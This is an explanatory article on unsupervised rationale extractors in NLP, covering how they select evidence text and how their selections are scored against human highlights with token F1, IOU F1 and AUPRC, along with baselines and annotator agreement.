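# How closely unsupervised rationale extractors agree with human-highlighted evidence

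## How an extractor learns to select text without human highlights

Rationale extraction is a natural language processing method for building text classifiers that show the evidence behind each prediction. An ordinary classifier reads a whole document and outputs a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose internal calculations give a reader little idea of which words led to the label. A rationale extractor splits the work between two networks. The *selector* reads the whole document and keeps part of it, called the *rationale*. The *predictor* receives only the rationale and outputs the label.

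For several collections of text, annotators have marked the words, phrases or sentences that they take to be the evidence for the label. Researchers can compare a model's rationales with these *human highlights*. Many extractors learn from labels alone, without any highlighted examples. How closely their selections match what a person would have marked varies a great deal between beer reviews, film reviews, the reading-comprehension questions of the MultiRC dataset and the sentence pairs of e-SNLI.

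### From a review to a predicted rating

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* and tried it on BeerAdvocate reviews, in which users describe a beer and give it up to five stars for qualities such as look, smell and palate. In their opening example, the reviewer gives five stars for look and four for smell. The review first calls the beer unexpected but delicious, then mentions "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", then describes the finish, the carbonation and a caramel aroma. A person marking the evidence for the look rating would choose the colour phrase, and perhaps the words about finish and carbonation that follow it. A good extractor should predict close to five stars for look and return roughly the same phrase.

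The selector, which Lei and colleagues call the generator, first gives every word a keep probability. It uses two recurrent networks, which process words one after another and update a running state. One processes the review forwards and the other backwards, so the combined state at each word reflects the text on both sides. A final layer turns each combined state into a keep probability. "Pleasant" can therefore get a high probability next to a colour and a low one next to an aroma.

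The selector then randomly draws a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop) for each word, using the probability it has just computed. The resulting string of ones and zeros is the *mask*. In the simpler version of the model, the draws are independent. In a second version, each draw also depends on the draws for earlier words, which makes it easier to keep whole phrases. The second version generally learned faster, but the two ended up with similar results.

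The predictor (the "encoder" in the original paper) is another recurrent network with its own parameters. It reads the kept words in order and converts its final state into a predicted rating from 0 (no stars) to 1 (five stars). If the mask kept only the colour phrase, the predictor receives only those six words.

### What the training rewards

Training adjusts both networks to reduce a single quantity. For one review, one rated quality and one mask, it is:

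cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of kept words) + λ₂ × (number of switches)

A switch is any point where a kept word follows a dropped one, or the reverse. The squared error favours rationales that suffice for an accurate prediction, the λ₁ term favours short ones, and the λ₂ term favours unbroken phrases over isolated words. Experimenters choose both weights by hand. For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁.

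These weights are small, but so are squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ₁ = 0.0003, keeping the six-word colour phrase from the middle of a review adds a penalty of 0.0018 for the words and 0.0012 for the two switches, or 0.003 in total. Six isolated words would add 0.009, since each brings two switches of its own. Keeping an entire review of average length, about 145 words, would add 0.0435, slightly more than the squared error of a prediction that is wrong by a full star (0.04). Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards dropping text and keeping a phrase only where it reduces the squared error by more than the penalty it adds.

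### Training the selector with sampled masks

The predictor can be trained by ordinary gradient descent because, for a given mask, its output changes smoothly with its parameters. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters slightly the opposite way. The selector is harder to train because each entry in a mask is either 0 or 1. Slightly raising the probability of keeping a word usually leaves the sampled mask unchanged, so no gradient passes back through the sampling step. Averaging over all possible masks would solve this in principle, but a 145-word review has 2¹⁴⁵ of them, more than 10⁴³.

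Lei and colleagues get round the problem with a sampling method in the style of REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning. The quantity to minimise is the expected cost, meaning the cost of each mask z weighted by its probability p(z). Its gradient with respect to the selector's parameters is the sum, over all masks, of cost(z) times the gradient of p(z). By a rule of calculus, the gradient of p(z) equals p(z) times the gradient of log p(z). Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over masks:

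gradient = average over sampled masks of [ cost(z) × gradient of log p(z) ]

The method only needs to estimate an average, which it can do from a few samples. The selector draws some masks, the predictor makes a prediction from each, and the resulting losses determine how much to lower each mask's probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the selector draws two masks for the amber-ale review. The first keeps the colour phrase, the predictor outputs 0.95, and the total loss is 0.0055. The second keeps six scattered words from the opening, the predictor outputs 0.7, and the total loss is 0.099. The update pushes against both masks, but eighteen times harder against the second. Because the probabilities of all masks must sum to one, many such steps shift probability from high-loss masks to low-loss ones.

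The method's weakness is that the selector gets only one score for the whole mask. If a mask that scored well contained the colour phrase and also a stray "the", the score does not separate them, and it takes many more draws to find that "the" contributed nothing. This makes the estimates noisy. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, describe REINFORCE training as high in variance and particularly sensitive to the choice of settings. Their alternative, FRESH, avoids joint training. It takes importance scores from an ordinary classifier given the full text, uses them to decide which words to keep, and trains a separate predictor on those words alone.

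### What "unsupervised" means here

The training loss does not use human highlights. The model learns from each review's star rating, but no annotation marks which words belong in the rationale. Lei and colleagues call the task unsupervised in this sense. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) train the same kind of model once on labels only and once with an extra loss term that penalises departures from the highlights.

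Training on labels alone does not reward agreement with people, but agreement arises when the text that predicts the label with the smallest penalty is also the text people mark. This is plausible for the look of a beer, because descriptions of colour are short and informative about the look rating. But suppose reviewers who find a beer delicious also tend to rate its look highly, so much so that the word "delicious" predicts the look rating just as well. At the weights used above, keeping that word adds a penalty of 0.0015, half that of the colour phrase. Training would then favour "delicious", which no annotator would accept as evidence about appearance.

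### Later designs: differentiable masks and target sparsity

Many of the published overlap scores come from two later models. Both keep a separate selector and predictor, but they replace REINFORCE and give the experimenter better control over *sparsity*, the share of the input that the selector keeps. With fixed weights λ₁ and λ₂, the experimenter doesn't know how much text a model will keep until after training it.

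Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, change the random draw itself. Their HardKuma distribution starts from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1. For each word, the selector computes two parameters that determine whether the distribution's curve is shaped like a bell, a slope or a U. The method stretches the range, for instance to between −0.1 and 1.1, then sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With both parameters at 0.5, about 16% of draws are exactly 0 and 21% are exactly 1. The rest fall in between, and the model scales the word's vector down accordingly.

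The model draws a uniform random number independently of the selector, then transforms it with a formula that depends on the selector. This formula has an ordinary derivative except at two isolated points, so gradients can flow from the prediction error through the mask into the selector, word by word. The probability of an exact 0 also has a simple closed form, so Bastings and colleagues can calculate the expected number of kept words directly. They steer this number to a chosen level by adjusting the weight on the length penalty during training, according to how far the selection is from the target. They use human highlights only for evaluation.

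Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, start from a principle in information theory. An information bottleneck is a compressed version of an input that retains as little as possible about the input itself and as much as possible about the label. In their model, Sparse IB, the compressed version is a subset of the document's sentences, so the selector keeps or drops whole sentences instead of words. The loss for one document is:

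loss = prediction loss + β × sum over sentences of KL(θ ‖ π)

Here θ is the keep probability that the selector gives to a sentence, π is a target such as 0.2 that the experimenter sets in advance, and β weights the second term (the experiments use β = 1). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a keep-or-drop choice it equals θ log(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log((1 − θ)/(1 − π)), which is zero when θ equals π and grows as the two move apart. With π = 0.2, a sentence with a keep probability of 0.05 adds about 0.09 to the loss, and one with a keep probability of 0.9 adds about 1.15. A high keep probability therefore lowers the total loss only if the sentence improves the prediction enough to offset this penalty.

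This term controls length fairly precisely. On MultiRC, with a target of 25% of sentences, Sparse IB kept 26% on average, while a comparison model that penalised only selections above the target kept 11%. At test time, Paranjape and colleagues drop the random draw and keep the top-ranked sentences up to the target share, which is 40% for film reviews, 25% for MultiRC and 20% for beer reviews. So every document gets a rationale of about the same relative length, however much evidence it contains.

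Sparse IB replaces REINFORCE, which its developers found unstable, with Gumbel-Softmax. This technique adds random noise to the selector's score for a sentence and passes the result through a steep curve, which gives a value close to 0 or 1 and still has a usable gradient. Dai and Goebel (2026) still use it in *Learn from A Rationalist*, combined with a penalty on the squared difference between actual and target length. They also describe a "chicken and egg" problem that no choice of sampling method removes: the selector needs a competent predictor to learn what matters, and the predictor needs sensible selections to become competent. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) instead train a single model as a classifier on the full text and fit the rationales to that classifier's behaviour. They list frequent mismatch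 with the spans that human annotators mark among the known problems of the older designs.

Human highlights can still influence an unsupervised model even when the loss doesn't use them. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) set a target of keeping about 15% of each text because the human highlights in their datasets cover roughly 10% to 20%. This target controls how much text their models select, but not which parts. Paranjape and colleagues go further and choose their settings by the overlap between rationales and highlights on development data. For beer reviews, where only the test set has highlights, they tune on the test set, so their beer scores are probably somewhat inflated. Lei and colleagues, by contrast, use the loss on development data to decide when to stop training, without looking at any annotations. All of these models count as unsupervised, but they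 receive different amounts of human guidance, so small differences between their overlap scores deserve some caution.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A high overlap score is evidence of *plausibility*, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how convincing an explanation is to people. They distinguish it from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. If an extractor predicted the rating for the amber ale's look from the words about its caramel aroma, the rationale would be implausible but would correctly show what the predictor had used. A separate program trained to imitate annotators might mark the colour phrase every time, whatever the classifier had relied on, which would be plausible but unfaithful. DeYoung and colleagues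 note that overlap with human highlights does not establish that a model relied on the text. The case for an extractor's faithfulness comes from its architecture, since the predictor has no access to the dropped words. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), accept that guarantee but point out that it covers only the predictor's input. It does not cover the selector, which has read the entire review and may have kept a phrase because of something elsewhere in the text that the reader of the rationale never sees.

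## Token F1, span IOU and AUPRC, and what their values mean

Researchers usually measure plausibility by scoring the overlap between rationales and human highlights from 0 to 1. DeYoung and colleagues chose token F1, IOU F1 and AUPRC for the ERASER benchmark. These metrics remain standard, and *Less Is Moral* (2026), on detecting hate speech and moral language, reports all three. None of them is easy to interpret on its own, because the same selection can score 0 under one version of a formula and 0.80 under another, and a score of 0.30 can be lower than a model would get by keeping the entire text.

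Most of the calculations use the same example, a text of 20 tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks). People highlighted tokens 3–6 and 13–16, eight in all. The selector kept tokens 4, 14, 15 and 19.

### Token F1

Tokens 4, 14 and 15 lie inside the highlights and token 19 does not. *Precision*, the share of selected tokens that people also highlighted, is 3/4 or 0.75. *Recall*, the share of highlighted tokens that the model also selected, is 3/8 or 0.375. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number:

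token F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.375 / (0.75 + 0.375) = 0.50

Counting tokens directly gives the same value:

token F1 = 2 × shared tokens / (selected tokens + highlighted tokens) = 2 × 3 / (4 + 8) = 0.50

Under this formula, length alone limits the score. If a selector picks four tokens and people highlight eight, at most four can match, so token F1 is at most 0.67. If people highlight a share p of the text and the selector keeps a share s, the best possible score is twice the smaller share divided by p + s, which reaches 1 only when the two lengths match. Sparse IB, the sentence-selecting model described above, keeps 40% of the sentences in a film review. In a set of reviews where annotators marked all the evidence, the highlights cover about 19% of the tokens. Even if every highlight fell inside the kept sentences, Sparse IB's token F1 could not rise much above 0.65.

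Some of the older beer-review results include only precision and the share of text kept. A selector that kept only token 4 would have a precision of 1.0 but a token F1 of 0.22, because it would miss seven of the eight highlighted tokens. High precision therefore shows that people would accept the selected words, but not that the model found most of the evidence. Liu and colleagues publish precision, recall, F1 and sparsity together, so a reader can tell whether a model chose the wrong words or too few.

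There are two common ways to calculate token F1 over a whole dataset. Suppose a second text has five tokens, people highlighted one, and the selector kept only that one, giving a token F1 of 1.0. The *macro* average is the mean of the two texts' scores, which is 0.75. The *micro* average pools the tokens from both texts first, giving 4 shared, 5 selected and 9 highlighted tokens, and a token F1 of 0.57. The software library ferret, which evaluates explanations, can compute both and uses the macro average by default. Macro averaging gives a one-line text as much weight as a page-long one, so the two averages can differ a good deal when text lengths vary.

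### IOU F1

Token F1 takes no account of whether the selected words form phrases. One alternative would be to count a selected phrase as correct only if it matches a highlighted phrase exactly, but DeYoung and colleagues consider this too harsh, because one extra token ruins the match and usually leaves the meaning intact. They use intersection over union (IOU) instead, a measure from computer vision. For two spans of text, it is the number of tokens in both divided by the number of tokens in either. The selector in the example kept three separate spans:

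| Selected span | Closest highlight | Tokens in both | Tokens in either | Span IOU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3–6 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 14–15 | 13–16 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 13–16 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A selected span counts as a match if its IOU with any highlighted span passes a threshold. Precision is the share of selected spans that match, recall is the share of highlighted spans that the model matched, and IOU F1 is their harmonic mean.

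DeYoung and colleagues define a match as an IOU of more than 0.5. No span in the example qualifies, so the IOU F1 is 0. If the rule were "at least 0.5", the span 14–15 would match, giving a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1/2 and an IOU F1 of 0.40. With a threshold of 0.1, the single token 4 would also match, raising precision to 2/3, recall to 1 and IOU F1 to 0.80.

The difference between "more than" and "at least" affects scores when highlights are short, because IOUs of exactly 0.5 are then common. In e-SNLI the average highlighted span is less than two tokens long, and a selector that keeps one word of a two-word highlight has an IOU of 0.5. Later papers mostly repeat the stricter wording. *EvalxNLP* (2025), which presents a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, requires an overlap above 50%, and *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) requires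 an IOU over 0.5. But the published scores depend on which test the code uses, and a program that tests for "at least" will give higher scores on e-SNLI than one that tests for "more than". Comparing IOU F1 scores on that dataset therefore requires checking the code behind each of them.

"More than 0.5" also has the advantage of pairing spans one to one. A highlight passes only if it contains more than half of the selected span's tokens, and two non-overlapping highlights can't both do that, so each selected span matches at most one highlight. By the same argument, each highlight matches at most one selected span. *A sharper definition of alignment for Panoptic Quality* points out, for the related problem of scoring segmentations, that one-to-one pairs make the numbers of missed and false segments well defined, and precision and recall depend on those numbers.

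With a threshold of 0.1, selected spans and highlights no longer have to match one to one. Suppose the selector kept tokens 3 and 5 but not token 4. Each kept token is a separate span with an IOU of 0.25 with the highlight 3–6, so counting selected spans gives two matches, while counting highlights gives one. DeYoung and colleagues count selected spans, and *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* counts highlights. The two counts agree at thresholds above 0.5 but can differ below that.

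Unlike token F1, IOU F1 is sensitive to whether the kept tokens form unbroken phrases. Keeping only tokens 3–6 gives a token F1 of 0.67, and so does keeping the scattered tokens 3, 5, 13 and 15. At the 0.5 threshold, the unbroken phrase has an IOU F1 of 0.67 and the scattered tokens have 0. A model that picks single words out of phrases that people highlighted whole can therefore have a moderate token F1 and an IOU F1 close to zero without any error in the calculation.

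### AUPRC

Token F1 and IOU F1 require a yes-or-no decision about every token. Many methods instead give each token a score, such as its attention weight in a classifier, which determines how much the token contributes to the network's summary of the text. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, evaluates how these scores rank the tokens, so it doesn't require a fixed cut-off.

Take five words from a beer review, with invented scores: "ruby" 0.9, "delicious" 0.7, "amber" 0.6, "caramel" 0.3 and "the" 0.1. People marking evidence for the look rating highlighted "ruby" and "amber". Lowering the cut-off one word at a time gives five selections:

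| Last word added | Words kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruby | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| delicious | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| amber | 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| caramel | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| the | 5 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, defines it as the sum of each rise in recall multiplied by the precision at that point. Recall rises by 0.5 at "ruby" and again at "amber", so the AUPRC is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83. ferret instead joins neighbouring points with straight lines, which gives 0.79 for the same ranking. The two methods give nearly the same value on long texts, because each step is small.

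Computed with the step sum, the AUPRC for these five words can range from 0.33, if both highlighted words come last, to 1, if both come first. Since even the worst ranking scores above 0, an AUPRC has to be interpreted against a reference point.

### What a model gets for keeping everything

The most useful reference point for token F1 is a model that makes no selection at all. If it keeps the whole text, its recall is 1 and its precision equals p, the share of tokens that people highlighted. Its token F1 is therefore:

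keep-everything token F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In the 20-token example p is 0.4, so keeping all 20 tokens gives an F1 of 0.57. The selector scored lower, at 0.50, although three of its four tokens were right. Keeping only those three tokens would still score just 0.55. A selector with perfect precision beats the keep-everything score only if its recall is higher than p.

This comparison penalizes short rationales, so it is useful to compare against random selection too. A selector that keeps a random share s of the tokens has an expected token F1 of 2ps / (p + s). Four random tokens from the example would score 0.27 on average, so the actual selector found far more highlighted text than chance would explain. A score between the random and keep-everything baselines means that the model can locate some of the evidence but misses enough of it to score below the full text. On MultiRC, for example,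 Sparse IB has a token F1 of 0.249, compared with about 0.21 for a random quarter of the text and 0.291 for keeping everything.

Paranjape and colleagues publish keep-everything scores, and DeYoung and colleagues publish both the share of text that people highlighted and the AUPRC of random token scores. The shares in this table come from validation data, while the published keep-everything scores are for test data, so the columns should agree only roughly:

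| Dataset | Share highlighted (p) | 2p / (1 + p) | Published keep-everything token F1 | Published random AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 18.5% | 0.31 | 0.291 | 0.186 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 21.6% | 0.36 | 0.337 | 0.244 |
| Film reviews, all evidence marked | 19.1% | 0.32 | 0.351 | 0.259 |
| e-SNLI | 25.6% | 0.41 | none | 0.357 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 27.1% | 0.43 | none | 0.594 |

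The formula comes within about 0.03 of each published keep-everything score. Part of the gap may come from averaging. If people highlighted 10% of one text and 30% of another, the keep-everything scores are 0.18 and 0.46, which average 0.32, while putting the average share of 20% into the formula gives 0.33. Because the curve 2p / (1 + p) flattens as p grows, the average of the per-text scores is never higher than the formula's value for the average share. This could explain why the MultiRC and FEVER scores are lower than the formula predicts. The film score is higher than predicted, perhaps because the share comes from only 50 reviews.

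ERASER has no beer reviews, but their highlighted share can be estimated by solving the formula for p, which gives p = F1 / (2 − F1). Paranjape and colleagues report an F1 of 0.384 for keeping all the text in beer reviews. If the highlighted share were the same in every review, it would be about 24%.

These reference points depend on the annotators' instructions as much as on the texts. The original film-review annotations, which were not meant to be complete, cover 7.5% of the validation text, which gives a keep-everything score of 0.14. When all the evidence is marked, that score rises to 0.32. A token F1 of 0.25 would be well above the first score but below the second. A score of 1 is not a realistic upper limit either, since people who highlight the same texts disagree with one another.

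### What random scores get

A random ranking is the natural baseline for AUPRC. If humans highlighted a share p of the tokens, the precision of a random ranking stays near p as recall rises from 0 to 1, so the area under the curve is about p. DeYoung and colleagues' random scores fit this closely on their longer texts. The random AUPRC is 0.186 on MultiRC, where 18.5% of tokens are highlighted, and 0.074 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, where 7.1% are.

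On short texts, random rankings do better than p. Suppose people highlighted one of five tokens. A random ranking is equally likely to put it in any position, and the AUPRC is 1 if it comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The average is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 = 0.46, more than twice the share of 0.2. For n tokens of which R are highlighted, the expected value of the step sum is:

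expected AUPRC = [ H + (R − 1)(n − H) / (n − 1) ] / n, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For a 16-token text with four highlighted tokens, which is close to the e-SNLI averages, the formula gives 0.37. DeYoung and colleagues found 0.357. The same effect appears in haspi's *External benchmarks*, part of the documentation for a package that scores online comments. On short social media posts with highlighted hate speech, random scores had an average AUPRC of about 0.29, while the share of highlighted tokens was 0.165.

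Text length doesn't fully explain why random scores exceed the highlighted share. Film reviews average 774 tokens, and at that length the formula adds less than 0.01 to a share of 19.1%, yet the published random score is 0.259. Perhaps the test reviews have denser highlights than the validation reviews. The formula is further off for CoS-E, where it predicts only about 0.35 but the random score is 0.594, more than twice the highlighted share. A published random score is therefore a safer reference than one calculated from p.

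CoS-E also shows that an AUPRC can be misleading without the random baseline. A classifier's attention weights scored 0.606 on CoS-E and 0.395 on e-SNLI, but they beat random scores by only 0.012 on CoS-E, compared with 0.038 on e-SNLI. On FEVER, attention scored 0.235 and gradients (which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each token) scored 0.232, both slightly worse than random.

Pooling the tokens of all texts into one ranking would avoid the short-text effect, but the score would then also depend on how words from different texts rank against each other. The haspi documentation reports a related score, the chance that a randomly chosen highlighted word outranks a randomly chosen unhighlighted one. For a fine-tuned version of BERT, a widely used language model, this was 0.831 within single posts and 0.590 when all posts were pooled. The severity of a post raises the scores of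 all its words, so in a pooled ranking a filler word from a violently hateful post can outrank a slur from a milder one. The per-text score is more relevant to a reader who sees an explanation next to a single text, because that reader needs the ranking within that text to be right.

### Different calculations under the name IOU

The term "IOU" covers several different quantities in this literature. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the number of tokens that are both selected and highlighted divided by the number that are either, with no threshold and no division into spans. In the 20-token example, that is 3/9, or 0.33. ferret calculates the same ratio and credits the definition to ERASER. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech detection, converts this ratio to 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU) and reports the result as IoU-F1. For any single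 text, this "IoU-F1" equals token F1, so agreement between the two is not additional evidence.

The next table applies each calculation to the original selection and to a model that keeps all 20 tokens as one span.

| Calculation | Tokens 4, 14, 15 and 19 | All 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Plain IOU ratio, no threshold | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU) | 0.50 | 0.57 |
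| IOU F1, more than 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| IOU F1, at least 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| IOU F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.67 or 1.00 |

The last cell has two values because the one long span has an IOU of 0.2 with each highlight. If the span can match only one highlight, recall is 1/2. If it can match both, recall is 1, and a model that didn't single out any part of the text gets a perfect score.

Paranjape and colleagues use ERASER's code with an IOU threshold of 0.1. The lower threshold matters most when the units a model selects differ in size from the passages people highlight. In BoolQ, the average highlighted passage has about 107 tokens and the average sentence about 20, so one correctly chosen sentence has an IOU of roughly 0.19 with the passage, which counts as a match at 0.1 but not at 0.5.

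BERT-to-BERT, a two-stage model trained on human highlights, shows the effect. DeYoung and colleagues reported a token F1 of 0.134 and an IOU F1 of 0.052 on BoolQ. Paranjape and colleagues' own version scored 0.184 on token F1 and 0.315 on IOU F1, six times the original figure. They couldn't reproduce the published results exactly, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference, but the modest gain in token F1 is unlikely to have raised IOU F1 that much by itself. On FEVER, where people highlighted whole sentences, the two versions have nearly the same IOU F1 (0.835 and 0.817). Paranjape and colleagues' results table lists the original 0.052 next to scores calculated at a threshold of 0.1, so readers who compare the rows directly will overestimate how much the newer models improved.

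IOU F1 also depends on whether neighbouring sentences count as one span or several. Paranjape and colleagues report an IOU F1 of 0.473 for keeping an entire film review. If the review were a single span, its IOU with a typical 13-token highlight would be about 0.02, and almost nothing would match even at a threshold of 0.1. They must therefore have treated each sentence as a separate span. A model that keeps everything then gets credit for every sentence that overlaps enough with a highlight, so it can score far above zero even on long documents. On film reviews, it scores higher than all of their unsupervised models.

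Token F1 is the safest of these measures for comparing papers because it needs no threshold and no rule for dividing text into spans, though papers can still average it differently. IOU F1 better indicates whether a rationale consists of readable phrases, but only for models scored with the same code and threshold.

### How human highlights enter unsupervised models

Even on the same metric, unsupervised models' scores depend on how much their developers used human highlights to set the amount of text the models keep and to choose which trained version to report.

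DeYoung and colleagues gave their unsupervised version of Lei and colleagues' model very little help of this kind. They fixed the penalty weights in advance and kept the version with the best predictions on validation data. Its token F1 was 0.000 on five of ERASER's seven datasets. For MultiRC and CoS-E, they attribute the zeros to a collapse in REINFORCE-style training. Someone who selected training runs by their overlap with human highlights would have discarded such runs and reported better ones without changing the model. Part of the gap between these scores and later ones may therefore come from how the runs were selected.

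Chen and colleagues also choose the trained version by prediction performance, but before training they set the rationale length (sparsity) according to the average length of the human highlights in the development data. Their models keep 10% of a beer review, for example, and 20% of the sentences in a MultiRC passage. Paranjape and colleagues suggest using human highlights to set their target π too, but in their experiments they tried ten values between 0.05 and 0.50 and kept the one with the best IOU F1.

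The share of a text that a selector keeps limits the token F1 it can reach. If people highlighted 20% of a text, a selector that keeps 5% can reach at most 0.40, one that keeps 20% can reach 1, and one that keeps 50% can reach 0.57. Matching the human length does little for a model that can't find the evidence, because a random 20% of the text would still score only 0.20. A high overlap score from a model with a human-derived length is therefore evidence that it chose the right passages, though some of its lead over an untuned competitor may come from the length.

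Choosing the rationale length that gives the highest overlap score can also make rationales longer than the ones people highlight. In the same text, random selections of 5%, 20% and 50% of tokens have expected token F1 scores of 0.08, 0.20 and 0.29. A selector that barely beats chance therefore scores higher by keeping more tokens, whatever people highlighted. This may be why Paranjape and colleagues settled on a target of 40% for film reviews, about twice the share of tokens that people highlighted, although the share of sentences containing a highlight is higher.

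Some recent studies control for rationale length. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) sets its models to keep about 10%, 20% or 30% of each text. Brinner and Zarrieß report one token F1 averaged over 19 selections of different sizes, and another for which the model keeps exactly as many tokens as people highlighted in that text. The second score takes the length of each rationale from the highlights, so it is not comparable with the score of a model that must also determine the length. When the selected and highlighted lengths are equal, a random selection has an expected token F1 of p, the fraction of tokens highlighted, which is the same as the AUPRC of a random ranking on a long text. In Brinner and Zarrieß's results, the two random scores are 0.222 and 0.220.

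## What people highlight, and how far they agree with each other

Every overlap score uses the human highlights as the correct answer, but annotators did a different task for each of the four datasets. They sorted the sentences of beer reviews by topic, picked out phrases that support a film review's verdict, identified the sentences needed to answer MultiRC questions, and marked single words in e-SNLI before writing an explanation.

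| Dataset | Unit | What annotators marked | Share of text marked | Average span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | Sentence | Every sentence about one quality, such as look | 18.5% (look), 15.6% (smell), 12.4% (palate) | about 14 tokens per sentence |
| Film reviews | Word or phrase | Evidence for the verdict, not necessarily all of it | 7.5%, or 19.1% with all evidence marked | 6.6 tokens, or 12.8 |
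| MultiRC | Sentence | The sentences needed to answer a question | 18.5% | 22.8 tokens |
| e-SNLI | Word | Words essential to the relation between two sentences | 25.6% | 1.6 tokens |

The shares and span lengths for the last three datasets are DeYoung and colleagues' validation figures. Other counts differ, sometimes widely. For film reviews, *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives a share of 11.3% and Jain and colleagues give 31%, probably because they counted different sets of annotations. A developer who sets the rationale length to match human highlights could therefore get very different models, depending on which figure they use.

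### Topic labels for beer, explanations for e-SNLI

McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) collected the beer annotations for *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* to test a program that identifies the quality each sentence discusses. Annotators labelled each sentence as feel, look, smell, taste, overall impression or ambiguous. They did not mark evidence for a rating. In one review, the whole sentence "Dark brown with a light tan head, minimal lace and low retention" is labelled as look, although "dark brown" doesn't reveal whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance.

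Lei and colleagues used these labels to test rationales, treating the sentences about a quality as the evidence for its rating. They chose beer reviews partly because they expected little ambiguity about what counts as evidence. They acknowledge that their model selects words while the labels cover whole sentences.

The highlighted shares for beer in the table are estimates, calculated as the selected share × precision / recall. This works because the share of tokens chosen by both the model and the annotators equals the selected share times precision, and also the highlighted share times recall. For example, *You Only Forward Once* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) lists a model that selects 18.4% of the tokens for look, with 83.9% precision and 83.5% recall, which gives a highlighted share of 18.5%. All three estimates are lower than the 24% implied by Paranjape and colleagues' keep-everything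 score, so the two groups probably used different reviews or qualities.

In MultiRC, the highlights are tied to each question rather than to its individual answers. ERASER turns each proposed answer into a separate true-or-false example, so correct and incorrect answers to the same question have the same highlighted sentences. Each example has about 2.3 highlighted sentences on average, and answering the question is supposed to require all of them.

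Each e-SNLI example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if it does neither. *e-SNLI* (2018), which introduced the dataset, focuses mainly on written explanations and offers the highlights as an additional resource. Annotators saw the correct label, marked the words they considered essential to it, and then wrote an explanation using those words. According to *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, at least half of the marked words had to appear in the explanation with the same spelling.

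*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the rules for each label. For entailment, annotators had to mark at least one word in the premise and could also mark words in the hypothesis. For contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each. For neutral pairs, they could mark only the hypothesis, to keep them from confusing the two sentences. Partly because of these rules, the share of marked words varies by label. Carton and colleagues found that it ranged from nearly 40% for entailment to 16% for neutral pairs.

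The instructions also told annotators to focus on non-obvious elements and leave out parts that the two sentences share. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) treats their highlights as the words that a plausible explanation should emphasise. But a prediction sometimes needs other words too. In one contradiction, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" on it in the hypothesis. Both sentences contain "man" and "couch", so the instructions discourage marking these words, although they help show that the sentences describe the same scene.

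### How much people agree

Cohen's κ (kappa) measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each mark 20 words of a 100-word text, and 15 of those words are the same. They agree on the 15 words that both marked and the 75 that neither marked, or 90 in total. Two people marking 20 words at random would agree on about 68, because 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. So κ is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The token F1 between the two people is 0.75.

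DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement on three of the datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | People per text | Cohen's κ | Token F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| MultiRC | 99 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| e-SNLI | 9,807 | 3 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

For film reviews and e-SNLI, the F1 column compares each annotator with a majority vote that includes that annotator's own marks. This raises the annotators' scores but not an extractor's, so the column doesn't show the score a perfect extractor could expect on those datasets.

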